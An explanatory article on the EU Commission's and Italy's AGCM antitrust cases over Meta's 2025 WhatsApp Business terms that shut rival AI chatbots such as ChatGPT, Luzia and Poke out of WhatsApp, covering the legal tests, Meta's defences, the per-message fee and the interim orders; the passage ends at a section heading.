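# The EU antitrust case over Meta's restrictions on rival AI chatbots in WhatsApp

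## What did Meta change on WhatsApp, and what is the Commission investigating?

Case AT.41034 is a European Commission investigation into whether Meta, WhatsApp's owner, broke EU competition law by shutting rival AI chatbots out of the messaging app. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms under which businesses use WhatsApp to reach customers. The new terms left its own chatbot, Meta AI, as the only general-purpose AI assistant on WhatsApp. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers questions and does tasks on any subject. The Commission opened the case on 4 December 2025, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to let rivals back in free of charge while it investigates. It has not decided whether Meta broke the law. In November 2026 the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) wrote in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that the main proceedings would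 settle that question.

### How a rival assistant reached WhatsApp users

WhatsApp had more than 2 billion users worldwide in 2025, including over 37 million in Italy, according to a 25 November decision by the Italian Competition Authority (AGCM, 2025). The app is free to use, but Meta earns money from it partly by selling businesses tools for messaging users, including the WhatsApp Business API. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands through which one company's software exchanges data with another's. Businesses use this API to connect their own systems to WhatsApp, so that an online travel agent, for example, can answer a customer's question in a chat rather than by phone.

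AI companies offered their assistants on WhatsApp through the same API as other businesses, and WhatsApp's systems treated them like any other business account. A user added the assistant as a contact, opened a chat and typed a question. WhatsApp passed the message through the API to the provider's servers, the provider's language model produced an answer, and the answer came back through the API and appeared in the chat.

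Meta classes answers of this kind as "service messages". Its developer page *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) restricts them to replies within an open 24-hour window, so an assistant could not use one to start a conversation. Meta charged nothing for these replies from November 2024 until 15 October 2025, according to the passages of the Commission's June decision that Schrepel cites.

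He also draws from it a short history of who used the API. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. Luzia, a Spanish assistant, joined in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. The WhatsApp Business Terms of Service and the WhatsApp Business Solution Terms govern businesses that want to deal with customers on WhatsApp. Neither limited general-purpose assistants before 15 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the press release that accompanied the June order.

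In March 2025, Meta began adding Meta AI to WhatsApp for users in Italy and other EU countries. The AGCM (2025) described the design in its decision of 22 July to open an investigation. Tapping a round icon in shifting colours on the main screen opened a chat with Meta AI. The search bar included the words "Ask Meta AI", and users could type a question there without opening a chat. They could also call on the assistant in group conversations. Meta added these features without users having to ask for them, and at the time of the AGCM's decision users seemed unable to remove the icon or the search feature.

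By November Meta had added two more ways to open Meta AI, an "Ask" button at the right of the search bar and an "Ask Meta AI" option that appeared when a user went to forward a message. No rival could have a place in the search bar. Users could add ChatGPT as a contact, but Meta AI's icon stayed on the main screen regardless. Meta AI therefore had an advantage over rival chatbots well before Meta closed the contact route to them.

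### The "AI Providers" clause

On 15 October 2025 Meta added a section headed "AI Providers" to the WhatsApp Business Solution Terms. The AGCM (2025) reproduced the section in its decision of 22 December. The section is a single long sentence, and most of the dispute depends on how its parts relate to one another.

The restriction applies to "providers and developers" of artificial intelligence or machine learning technologies. It lists large language models, generative AI platforms and general-purpose assistants only as examples, and the list ends with "similar technologies as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". Read literally, this covers a great many software companies, including many that have never built a general chatbot.

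A purpose test keeps the clause from barring software companies in general from WhatsApp. An AI provider may not use the WhatsApp Business Solution, "whether directly or indirectly", to offer its technology to users when that technology is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer. "Indirectly" presumably stops a provider from going through another firm's account. Meta again reserves "sole discretion", this time to decide what counts as primary.

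The AGCM gives the example of a restaurant that lets customers order over WhatsApp. A customer asks for two pizzas at eight o'clock, and a language model reads the message, checks the menu and confirms the order. The AI is ancillary because it only helps the restaurant sell food, so the bot can stay on WhatsApp.

Now suppose the same customer opens a chat with ChatGPT and asks for a pizza recipe, then for help with a letter to the landlord. The AI's answers are the whole product here, so AI is the primary functionality and the chatbot must leave WhatsApp, even though both chats could run on the same underlying model.

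The AGCM reads the ban as still allowing an AI company that joined WhatsApp after 15 October to have a business account, provided it uses the account for something other than connecting people to its chatbot. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could presumably use one to answer customers' billing questions.

The clause is harder to apply to cases in between, such as a language school whose WhatsApp bot chats with pupils in Spanish all day, or a travel agent's bot that has started giving general advice. It sets no threshold for when the AI is primary, such as a share of messages or a list of permitted subjects, and its wording covers more than general-purpose assistants. A provider in doubt would have to ask Meta, which competes with some of the firms that might ask.

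The discretion hardly matters for the best-known chatbots, because Meta confirmed to the AGCM that all general-purpose assistants other than Meta AI would leave WhatsApp, without exception. Meta still excludes them by default and permits them only in countries where it is "legally required" to do so. In October 2026, its list of these countries consisted of Brazil, Türkiye and the thirty countries of the European Economic Area (EEA), which are the EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

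### Two dates, and the companies they hit

Meta applied the clause in two stages. The ban took effect on 15 October 2025 for providers whose assistants did not yet have a WhatsApp account. Assistants already on WhatsApp, including ChatGPT and Luzia, could operate much as before until 15 January 2026, which gave their providers three months to wind up the service and move users elsewhere.

Teresa Ribera, the Commission member responsible for competition, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that Meta AI was the only assistant left on WhatsApp from 15 January. She named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke as assistants that users could reach until then. The situation was different in Italy, where the national competition authority, the AGCM, had intervened in December. The AGCM's list of assistants also included Copilot.

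Some of these companies had more to lose than others. ChatGPT had been available on its own since November 2022 and was already the most widely used AI chatbot when it appeared on WhatsApp, which gave OpenAI an additional way to reach users. Luzia's developer, Factoria Elcano, launched its chatbot on WhatsApp and Telegram in April 2023 and didn't release a separate mobile app until January 2024 or a web version until April 2025.

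The Interaction Company of California, a start-up founded in Palo Alto in June 2024, built Poke to run inside messaging services that people already use, including iMessage, WhatsApp and ordinary text messages. Users connect their email, calendar and files, and can then move a meeting or book a trip by exchanging a few texts. Poke could survive without WhatsApp, but it would lose one of the few places where people can use it.

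Some providers tried to negotiate with Meta. OpenAI said it was willing to contribute money and staff towards running the infrastructure, and Elcano asked Meta to exempt at least certain types of message. The AGCM found that these efforts failed. It also recorded complaints from some providers about how little time they had to close down.

### The legal terms

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbids companies from abusing a dominant market position. Article 54 of the EEA Agreement extends the same rule to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A company is dominant, roughly, if it has enough market power to set terms without worrying much about how competitors and customers will respond. Dominance is legal, but it brings a stricter standard of conduct, so a refusal to deal that would be unremarkable from a small firm may be unlawful from a dominant one.

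The European Commission suspects that Meta dominates consumer communication apps, the market that includes WhatsApp, and has used that position to hold back competitors in the neighbouring market for AI assistants. Meta entered the assistant market late and is not accused of dominating it, but the dominance and the harm can be in different markets, as the AGCM explained when it opened its own case. The Commission has concluded so far that Meta has "at first sight" been dominant in consumer communication apps across the EEA since at least January 2023.

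The Commission can order interim measures, which are temporary, before it finishes an investigation. Under Article 8(1) of Regulation 1/2003, which governs how it enforces EU antitrust rules, it must show an infringement "at first sight" (*prima facie*), a lower standard of proof than a final decision requires. It must also show that action is urgent because of the risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The June 2026 order is an interim measure, so its findings are provisional.

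### What the Commission opened on 4 December 2025

The Commission set out to examine whether the new policy breached EU competition rules by keeping outside AI providers from offering their services through WhatsApp in the EEA. According to SCL's *European Commission opens antitrust investigation into Meta’s new policy* (2025), a trade-press account from the same day, businesses could still use AI for support functions such as automated customer service. The case therefore began with the contract and its distinction between primary and ancillary uses. The Commission did not set out to examine the placement of Meta AI's icon and search bar inside the app, which had prompted the Italian investigation in July.

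At first the case covered the EEA except Italy. The AGCM had widened its own investigation to the new terms nine days earlier, on 25 November, and was already considering a temporary order. When the Commission opens proceedings, national authorities normally lose the power to apply Article 102 to the same conduct. The Commission's exclusion of Italy allowed the AGCM to continue, but only on the policy's effects in Italy.

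Complaints from competitors prompted the Commission to act. Reporting on the order in June 2026, GDN Online listed three complainants: The Interaction Company of California, the French start-up Agentik and an unnamed Spanish rival. The list is probably incomplete, because Ribera said that half of the complainants were AI companies from the United States, which is impossible with only three. She cited the figure as evidence that the case was not protectionist, an accusation often made against EU action on American technology companies.

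When the case opened, a WhatsApp spokesperson said that "the claims are baseless", GDN Online reported. Ribera told reporters in Brussels that day that she was considering interim measures, a faster remedy, "to ensure that this could not blow up", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Risks Temporary Ban on WhatsApp AI Plan Amid EU Probe* (2025).

Opening a case commits the Commission to investigating. It is not a finding that Meta is dominant or that the policy is unlawful, and by itself it did not oblige Meta to change anything, so the January deadline for existing providers could pass as planned. If the Commission comes to think that it can prove an infringement, it must send Meta a Statement of Objections, which sets out its provisional case, and give Meta the chance to reply. The investigation can end in a prohibition with a fine, in binding promises from Meta, or in the Commission dropping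 the matter.

The investigation has no deadline. The European Commission says its length depends on how complex the case is, how far the companies cooperate and how they use their rights of defence. The June order expires in June 2029 at the latest, and Ribera hopes to have a decision before then.

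## Why might shutting out rival assistants be illegal, and what does Meta answer?

A dominant company's refusal to deal with a rival breaks EU competition law only under certain conditions, and lawyers disagree about whether Meta's treatment of rival assistants meets them. The answer depends largely on whether the law requires that a rival be unable to manage without WhatsApp, or only that Meta built the Business API for other companies to use.

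### From messaging to AI assistants

The Commission's theory of how Meta's conduct harms competition begins with the market for consumer communication apps, such as Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use to write to and call each other. The Commission treats the whole EEA as one market. According to *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* (2026), an analysis of the June order by the law firm Steptoe, the provisional finding that Meta is dominant in this market rests on WhatsApp's large European user base and strong network effects. A messaging app becomes more useful as more of a person's contacts join it. Anyone who leaves WhatsApp for a smaller app has to persuade friends and family to switch too, so few people leave and new apps struggle to get started.

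The Commission provisionally considers that this dominance began in January 2023, three months before Luzia joined WhatsApp, and that Meta was still dominant when it shut the assistants out.

The European Commission describes the October 2025 ban as, at first sight, a refusal of access to "an infrastructure developed for and previously open to third parties". This description matters legally because a company has less freedom to refuse access to something it built for others than to something it built for itself, and cutting off an existing customer is harder to defend than turning away a new one.

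The alleged harm is in a separate market, for general-purpose AI assistants. Ribera said Meta seemed to expect to use WhatsApp's reach to benefit its own assistant and "foreclose rivals", meaning shut them out or leave them too weak to compete. In a February statement accompanying the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), she had similarly said that dominant technology companies could not be allowed to "leverage their dominance to give themselves an unfair advantage".

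If Meta bans rival assistants, some people who want an assistant inside WhatsApp will use Meta AI because it is the only one there. Their conversations will give Meta, and not its rivals, information that could help it improve the product and attract more users. According to Steptoe, the Commission is concerned about which assistants gain users and data early on, while small companies and new entrants can still challenge the large ones.

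This theory fits Luzia and Poke better than ChatGPT, which had a huge following before it joined WhatsApp. Harm to two start-ups would not be enough to prove a violation, because Article 102 protects competition rather than individual competitors. The Commission needs to show that companies like these could put real competitive pressure on the bigger assistants, and that losing WhatsApp would weaken that pressure.

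The Commission has to prove both dominance and abuse under Article 102, because it had no specific rule against what Meta did. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets fixed duties for designated large platforms, including Meta, but Steptoe argues that none of those duties fits this case. Article 7 of the DMA, for example, requires messaging services to open up to rival communication services, but not to admit AI assistants to a business API.

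### Must WhatsApp be indispensable?

The strictest test for a refusal of access comes from *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, a small Austrian daily newspaper. A much larger competitor, Mediaprint, ran the only nationwide home-delivery service for newspapers, and Bronner wanted to pay to use it.

The Court held that Mediaprint's refusal would be an abuse only if three conditions were met. The refusal had to be likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the daily newspaper market, it had to lack an objective justification, and the delivery service had to be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner could sell papers by post, in shops and at kiosks, even if those routes were less convenient. He also could not rely on being too small to afford a delivery network. He would have had to show that a second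 network made no economic sense even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's.

The test is strict because a duty to share can discourage investment. A company has less reason to build a delivery network if its competitors can insist on using it, and those competitors have less reason to build their own.

Meta would have a strong case under *Bronner*, because ChatGPT, Luzia and Poke all have other ways to reach users. These alternatives may bring in fewer users than WhatsApp, but the court in *Bronner* counted kiosks as an alternative to home delivery of newspapers even if they were less advantageous. The smallest developers have the most to lose, but difficulties that come from a company's size carry little weight under *Bronner*.

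The Court took a different approach in its February 2025 judgment in *Android Auto*. Android Auto is Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. The Italian energy company Enel had an app, JuicePass, that helped drivers find and book charging points for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, and Google refused. In April 2021 the AGCM decided that Google had abused its dominance, and Google challenged the decision in the Italian courts.

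According to *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (Castillo de la Torre, 2025), a set of slides giving the personal views of a director in the Commission's Legal Service, the AGCM had tried to fit its case into the *Bronner* criteria. It argued that drivers had no other convenient and safe way to use Enel's JuicePass app at the wheel. But Enel was doing well without Android Auto. As the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) explains, access would only have made JuicePass more attractive to consumers, and the Italian court asked whether that was enough to make access indispensable.

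The Court of Justice ruled that access did not have to be indispensable. When a dominant company has developed a platform for others to use, and not solely for its own business, refusing access can be an abuse even if the rival can survive without it. The *Bronner* concern about investment is weaker because the company has already chosen to share what it built. Clifford Chance notes that the Court had set aside the indispensability test in earlier cases about the destruction of an asset (*Lithuanian Railways*) and how a service was integrated (*Google Shopping*).

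The *Android Auto* judgment seems to fit WhatsApp well. Meta built its business API for outside companies, and AI providers were among those that used it. Meta does not need the API to let friends message each other. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a competition law blog post, applies the judgment to the new WhatsApp terms and calls them a refusal to deal.

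If *Android Auto* applies, the Commission still has to show that the refusal could harm competition, and Meta can still try to justify it. The Court said in that judgment that a refusal could be anticompetitive even if the company it affected stayed in the market and grew. OpenAI's success outside WhatsApp would then help Meta less than it would under *Bronner*.

Steptoe describes another way around *Bronner*, which is that the Commission can establish an abuse more easily when a dominant company withdraws access it has already granted. In the classic example, *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the Court of Justice found an abuse when a chemical company stopped supplying an ingredient to an Italian drug maker after deciding to produce the finished drug itself. Meta likewise cut off companies that its own assistant competes with, but the argument is weaker for developers that had not yet joined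 WhatsApp when Meta changed the terms, because they had no access to lose.

Even so, Steptoe expects indispensability to decide the main case. It says the Commission will have to prove that the API is "genuinely indispensable" to competing assistants, and more than an "attractive input", and that withdrawing it eliminates effective competition. This prediction is hard to accept as it stands because Steptoe does not discuss *Android Auto*, which concerned a platform that merely made a rival's product more attractive. The prediction is more plausible if Meta can persuade the courts that it never opened the API to assistants in the relevant sense.

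### Meta's three defences

Meta says it built the API to help businesses serve their customers, not to distribute chatbots, and that developers should launch AI products through app stores and their own websites. If the courts accept this, Meta can argue that assistants were using a customer-service tool for something else, and that *Bronner* should apply after all.

The history of the API counts against this argument. Assistants had used it for two and a half years before Meta added any limit on them to its terms. Google had made a similar distinction in *Android Auto*, where it had opened its system to some kinds of app, such as media and messaging apps, but had no template for charging apps. The Court held that the missing template did not by itself justify the refusal, and that Google might have to create one.

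Ribera stressed that the Commission was not asking Meta to create a "new technical engineering solution", only to return to what it had done before January. But a channel for talking to customers is not quite the same as a platform for apps, and *Android Auto* leaves some room to argue about how broadly to define the users a platform was built for.

**Meta says assistants have other ways to reach people.** It points to app stores, websites, email services, partnerships and operating systems, according to a Reuters report reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. This argument has some support. Çelebi (2026) reported in *Italy becomes test case for Meta’s third-party AI chatbot pricing model* that OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft sent their WhatsApp users to alternatives such as app stores and websites as the ban approached.

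The Commission rejected the argument that access to WhatsApp was unnecessary, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, a summary of the full decision published in October 2026. Users can reach rival assistants in other ways, but with more effort. Someone who wants ChatGPT has to leave WhatsApp and open or install something else, while Meta AI is already on the screen. Whether that difference matters legally depends on the test, because a less convenient alternative can defeat the claim under *Bronner*, while under *Android Auto* the Commission can argue that the inconvenience causes the harm.

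**Chatbots strained WhatsApp's systems.** Meta says the API was not designed for the traffic that assistants generate. This is plausible up to a point, since a shop may send one message to confirm an order, whereas a conversation with an assistant typically takes dozens, according to eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe*. EU law also allows technical defences. In *Android Auto*, the Court accepted that a company could refuse access if granting it would be technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity.

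MLex reports that the Commission did not accept technical pressure as a reason for excluding assistants, and Ribera said Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes. The defence is harder to believe because Meta's terms restrict companies based on what their AI is for and set no limit on how many messages they send. An airline could keep a support bot that answered millions of customers, while a new assistant with a few hundred users had to leave. Meta could have capped traffic or charged every heavy user of the API, and OpenAI had already offered to contribute to the infrastructure.

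### The March 2026 fee

The Commission sent Meta a Statement of Objections on 9 February 2026. Meta replied on 2 March and two days later published a revised policy that let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a fee. A Meta spokesperson said the company would support them "for the next 12 months" in response to the Commission's proceedings, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

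Meta had already tried this approach in Italy, where it began charging on 16 February. Charges in the rest of the EEA started on 11 March. Meta charged for each message the assistant delivered, so an answer split into three messages incurred three charges. The Italian rate was €0.0572 a message, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026). eWeek, citing TechCrunch, gives a range from €0.0490 to €0.1323 across the countries where Meta charged.

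These small amounts add up over a month of use. The table shows what a provider would have paid Meta for one user over a 30-day month at three levels of activity.

| Messages from the assistant | Lowest rate (€0.0490) | Italy (€0.0572) | Highest rate (€0.1323) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 a day | €2.94 | €3.43 | €7.94 |
| 10 a day | €14.70 | €17.16 | €39.69 |
| 30 a day | €44.10 | €51.48 | €119.07 |

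The provider of an assistant with a million Italian users at the middle level would have owed Meta about €17 million a month, on top of the cost of computing the answers. It would be very hard to offer a free assistant on those terms. The heaviest users would also cost the most, which gives the provider a reason to make its product less engaging.

In April the Commission sent Meta a second set of objections, taking the preliminary view that the fee was "in effect equivalent to the previous access ban" (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, 2026). It extended its investigation to Italy the same month. Marvin von Hagen, chief executive of The Interaction Company of California, had already called the fee "vexatious pricing" and said it made operating on WhatsApp as impossible as the ban had. He had an interest in saying this as a complainant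 in the case, but his claim is broadly right on the arithmetic for free assistants that people use often.

It supports him less well for a paid assistant whose users send a couple of questions a day. Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" when she announced the June order, but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). MLex reports that the full decision rejected Meta's claim that the fees restored meaningful access.

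The Commission can object to Meta's fee without arguing that all fees are illegal. In *Android Auto*, the Court accepted that Google could ask for appropriate payment for developing a template. The trouble with Meta's fee was its size and that only AI providers paid it. Meta told other businesses in March that they would continue to send the same kind of reply for free.

Meta's other prices also make the fee look high. A July 2025 price list reproduced by the messaging vendor Gupshup (2025) shows that WhatsApp charged €0.0572 for a marketing message in Italy and €0.0248 for a "utility" message, such as an order confirmation. WhatsApp later charged the same €0.0572 for an assistant's reply, even though the user had asked for it.

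Meta has since launched its own AI agent, which businesses can use to answer customers on WhatsApp. It costs roughly 4 to 5 US cents a message, including AI processing and delivery, according to Meta (2026). Digital Watch puts the Italian fee for rival assistants at about 6.9 US cents for delivery alone. The products differ, since Meta's agent is not a general-purpose assistant, but the comparison makes it harder to explain the fee by the cost of carrying messages.

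Crofts (2026) reported in *WhatsApp suspends AI chatbot fee* that Meta suspended the fee in May, initially for a month, to make room for talks with the Commission. The talks did not prevent the June order. According to Chan, Meta responded that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay".

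That was misleading in June. European businesses did pay for marketing messages and some other kinds, but they had not paid for ordinary replies to users since November 2024. The assistants' providers were asking for the same free replies that other businesses received.

Meta's complaint became more accurate on 1 October 2026, when Meta began charging businesses for these replies at the same rates as utility messages. AI providers in the EEA remain exempt. A European shop now pays when its support bot answers a customer on WhatsApp, while OpenAI would pay nothing for a reply from ChatGPT. Meta created this difference by raising its prices for everyone else, but the difference may help Meta in the main case. A fee charged equally to all businesses would be harder to describe as a disguised ban, and it could be much lower. At the July 2025 utility rate for Italy, a user receiving ten messages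 a day would cost a provider €7.44 a month instead of €17.16.

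## What did the Italian authority find, and why did its case end?

Italy's AGCM (2025) opened case A576 against Meta on 22 July 2025, before WhatsApp's business terms changed, when people could still use ChatGPT and other assistants on WhatsApp. Its initial concern was that Meta had built its own assistant into the app. The AGCM added the exclusion of rivals to the case in November and ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December. It closed the case in June 2026 without deciding whether Meta had broken the law.

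### Meta AI as a tied product

The July case was about tying, which means supplying one product only together with another. A company that dominates the market for the first product can use tying to get the second to customers it would otherwise have to win over. The AGCM cited the *Microsoft* case, in which the EU's General Court ruled against Microsoft in 2007 for building Windows Media Player into Windows. Everyone who bought Windows got the player, and makers of rival players had to persuade people to install a second one. WhatsApp users similarly received Meta AI without asking for it, and apparently could not remove it.

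Tying requires two separate products. If Meta AI were a feature of WhatsApp, like voice notes, adding it would look more like an ordinary improvement to the app. The AGCM argued that people use a messaging app to reach other people and an assistant to get answers, and that the two run on different technology. Meta also offered Meta AI on a separate website, which makes it hard to argue that the assistant is merely part of WhatsApp.

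The AGCM thought this integration had turned WhatsApp's users into potential Meta AI users almost overnight, without Meta having to compete for them. It also worried that users would become dependent on Meta AI, because the assistant remembers details from earlier chats and may give more useful answers over time. On 29 July, AGCM officials and Italy's financial police inspected the offices of Meta's Italian subsidiary, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta* (2025).

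To show that Meta was dominant, the AGCM cited an estimate of about 37 million WhatsApp users in Italy. It also cited an industry report in which about 90% of Italians used WhatsApp every month, compared with 47.7% for Messenger, which Meta also owns, and 47.2% for Telegram. The 37 million estimate, which came from a forecast published in 2021, does not fit well with the 90% figure, since it is only about 63% of Italy's population of 59 million. By December the AGCM had Meta's own data, in which more than 80% of the population used WhatsApp every month.

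The AGCM also estimated in December that WhatsApp and Messenger together had 60–70% of the EU market for such apps, measured by monthly users. Snapchat and Telegram had 10–20% each. These shares are rough, because the AGCM had only worldwide figures for the other apps and assumed that the proportion of their users in the EU was the same as WhatsApp's. Meta would still lead even if the estimates were off by a fair amount.

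### A second theory in November

On 25 November the AGCM (2025) extended the case to the new business terms, which it provisionally considered a refusal of access. The tying theory was that Meta gave its own assistant a better place in the app than ChatGPT could have, while the refusal theory was that Meta excluded ChatGPT from WhatsApp altogether.

Meta could fix either problem without fixing the other. Letting users remove the Meta AI icon would help with the tying complaint but leave Luzia banned, while readmitting Luzia would still leave Meta AI as the only assistant in the search bar. The AGCM saw the two problems as parts of one sequence, in which rival assistants were on WhatsApp first, Meta AI joined them with better placement, and Meta then removed the rivals.

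The AGCM considered two temporary measures. One would suspend the new terms, and the other would stop Meta from making Meta AI still more prominent at its rivals' expense. Italian law sets much the same conditions for such measures as EU law. The AGCM's board heard Meta, OpenAI and The Interaction Company of California on 16 December. Luzia's developer, Elcano, sent written comments.

### How much rivals depended on WhatsApp

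Elcano had the most concrete evidence, because in 2024 it had already tried to move users of its assistant, Luzia, from WhatsApp to its own app. Luzia's total monthly users fell by 50–60% after that attempt, according to the interim order of the AGCM (2025). Elcano expected the forced move in January 2026 to go worse, since people who stayed on WhatsApp would find Meta AI there. It predicted that 25–50% of Luzia's WhatsApp users would follow it elsewhere in the best case, and at most 20% in the worst. Elcano also said it could not transfer users' past interactions, so the assistant would be less useful at first to those who moved.

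Meta replied that people already used Luzia mostly in its own app. If that is true, Elcano is more likely to survive without WhatsApp. But the failed migration is good evidence that many users will not follow an assistant to another app, even when its developer wants them to.

Poke was just starting in Europe, so Interaction argued from the product's design. It said a separate app would "distort" an assistant built to work inside people's conversations, and that most users would leave. Text messages were a poor substitute in Europe, where users might have to pay to text an American number. Interaction said the ban's impact could be "existential" and would make raising money harder. These were predictions from a company with a stake in the outcome, but the AGCM accepted that Poke could work only in messaging apps and that no other such app had WhatsApp's reach.

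OpenAI could not claim that ChatGPT needed WhatsApp to survive. It argued instead that WhatsApp reached different people. Most of those using ChatGPT there had never used it before, OpenAI said, and almost all of them used it only there. When it sent notifications encouraging them to switch to its app, only a tiny share did. Italy had more users of the WhatsApp version on average than any other country, with 500,000 to 1 million a week. (The AGCM published many figures as ranges to protect business secrets.)

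An internal OpenAI document from June 2025 supports part of this account. It describes WhatsApp as a place for new users to try ChatGPT "before graduating them" to OpenAI's own app, and as a way to "counter Meta's distribution advantage". OpenAI's staff wrote it four months before the ban, so it is more convincing than arguments prepared for a hearing. It also helps Meta's case a little, because it shows that OpenAI saw WhatsApp partly as a route to its main product.

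Meta called WhatsApp a "marginal" way to distribute general-purpose assistants. It pointed out that people in Italy downloaded the ChatGPT app 981,000 times a month, and that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini accounted for 98% of web traffic to AI chatbots. Gemini had never been on WhatsApp. But Google can put Gemini on Android phones and in its search engine, so its success is weak evidence that Luzia or Poke could manage without WhatsApp.

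The AGCM responded by citing Meta's own figures, which showed that more than half of the prompts Italians sent to Meta AI came through WhatsApp. Meta had also told investors that its assistant was used most on WhatsApp. This evidence shows that WhatsApp can be a valuable channel, but it doesn't measure the channel's value to rivals, whose assistants would probably be used less than Meta AI because people have to add them as contacts.

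### Had Meta invited the assistants in?

The AGCM also collected evidence against Meta's claim that it had built the API for customer service and never for chatbots. At a 2022 conference on business messaging, Meta had presented conversations with AI chatbots as part of WhatsApp's future. In a later document about building AIs for Messenger and WhatsApp, Meta promised to make it "easy for any developer to get started".

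Meta had also made money from the assistants. Elcano said it paid Meta about $5,000 a month soon after Luzia's launch, and its payments grew to more than $1 million a little over a year later. When Meta made service messages free in November 2024, it expressly included "AI-enabled conversational experiences". Meta argued that this price change concerned businesses talking to their customers, and the phrase is broad enough to allow that reading. It is harder to explain why Meta would accept such large sums from Luzia if it considered general-purpose assistants a misuse of the API.

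The AGCM found that Meta had produced no real evidence that WhatsApp could not handle the assistants' traffic. Their messages made up less than 1% of the 150 billion sent on WhatsApp each day. That total includes private chats, while Meta's complaint was about the business API and the systems connected to it, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Stronger evidence against Meta's claim is that it kept the same infrastructure open to business chatbots and to Meta AI.

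OpenAI's account of its talks with Meta also counts against the technical defence. OpenAI said that after it offered staff and money, Meta told it the issue was a matter of strategic rather than commercial priorities. Meta later said that use of the assistants had grown enough to require significant resources, which it wanted to spend elsewhere.

Meta stressed that the ban affected fewer than ten of about 600,000 EU business accounts using the API. That was a weak defence because the accounts it removed belonged to companies competing with Meta AI.

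### Why the AGCM would not wait

A final decision was due by 31 December 2026, almost a year after the ban would take full effect. The AGCM argued that by then it could reopen WhatsApp to rivals but could not give them back the users and investment they had lost. It cited an estimate that the EU market for generative AI would grow from $4.4 billion in 2024 to $11.7 billion in 2026. Some of the damage had already begun, because providers were moving their users elsewhere before the January deadline.

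The AGCM expected people to get used to Meta AI while it was the only assistant on WhatsApp. Meta replied that people could easily download another chatbot, that many already used several, and that use of Meta AI on WhatsApp in Italy was falling. The AGCM's data give Meta's position some support, since at most about 2% of WhatsApp's Italian users used Meta AI on a given day in November 2025. But Meta's chief executive had told investors in April that people would have less reason to switch once an assistant knew them and remembered their conversations. The risk of lock-in was therefore real, but it rested on a forecast of how people would behave.

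The AGCM had weaker support for its argument that Meta would gain training data its rivals could never match. Meta said it was not "at the moment" training its model on conversations with users in Italy. The AGCM had reason to distrust this, because in July it had found that Meta denied such use in a notice in the Meta AI chat but suggested the opposite on its privacy pages. However, the AGCM did not show how much those conversations would improve the assistant.

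### The order of 22 December

The AGCM ordered Meta to suspend the October terms immediately, as far as they affected Italy. The order covered both assistants already on WhatsApp and new ones. Meta had fifteen days to report on how it was complying, although it had asked for at least twenty working days to carry out any measures. For each day of delay, the AGCM could impose a penalty of up to 5% of Meta's average daily worldwide turnover, or about €21 million based on 2024 revenue of €152 billion.

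The AGCM considered a second measure, on Meta AI's prominence, but did not adopt it. It thought suspending the terms was enough for the time being and left the question of tying to the main investigation. Meta could therefore keep adding Meta AI features to WhatsApp while the case continued.

The order did not set a price for access. The AGCM had written that Meta could address technical problems or inadequate payment through "reasonable and proportionate" measures, which could include a fee. Rival assistants could stay on WhatsApp in Italy after 15 January, but from February their providers had to pay Meta's per-message fee.

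Meta had sixty days to challenge the order before the regional administrative court in Lazio, or 120 days to petition the President of the Republic. It is unclear whether Meta did either.

The AGCM adopted the order 27 days after opening the interim procedure, while the Commission took just over six months from opening its own case. In *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright gave the Commission the "Bronze-medal" for speed.

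### The Commission takes over

When the AGCM announced the order on 24 December, it said it was coordinating with the Commission (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority orders Meta to suspend the terms*, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission extended its own case to Italy, which it had previously left out. The AGCM then lost jurisdiction (MLex, *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case*, 2026), and on 8 June it announced that it had closed the case, A576. The Commission issued its own interim order the next day.

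The Italian findings therefore remain provisional. The AGCM had concluded only that Meta's new terms appeared abusive on a summary examination, and made no final finding on tying.

It is unclear whether the Commission is now investigating tying. The Reuters article *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026) reported that the Commission had extended its investigation into "the same issue", which it described as the installation of Meta's AI tool on WhatsApp. The AGCM also closed the whole case, which suggests that the Commission took over both theories, since an authority loses jurisdiction only over conduct that the Commission is investigating.

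Accounts of the Commission's own work, however, suggest that tying has probably played no part in its case so far. The law firm Houthoff's *A rare show of force* describes the investigation as concerning the October 2025 policy change. Gazette.ie reported in *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* that the Commission had provisionally found a refusal of access. MLex's summary of the full June decision covers the ban and the fee but doesn't mention tying. If that is right, Meta could lose the Commission's case and still keep Meta AI's icon and search bar in WhatsApp.

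## Why did the Commission order free access before deciding the case?

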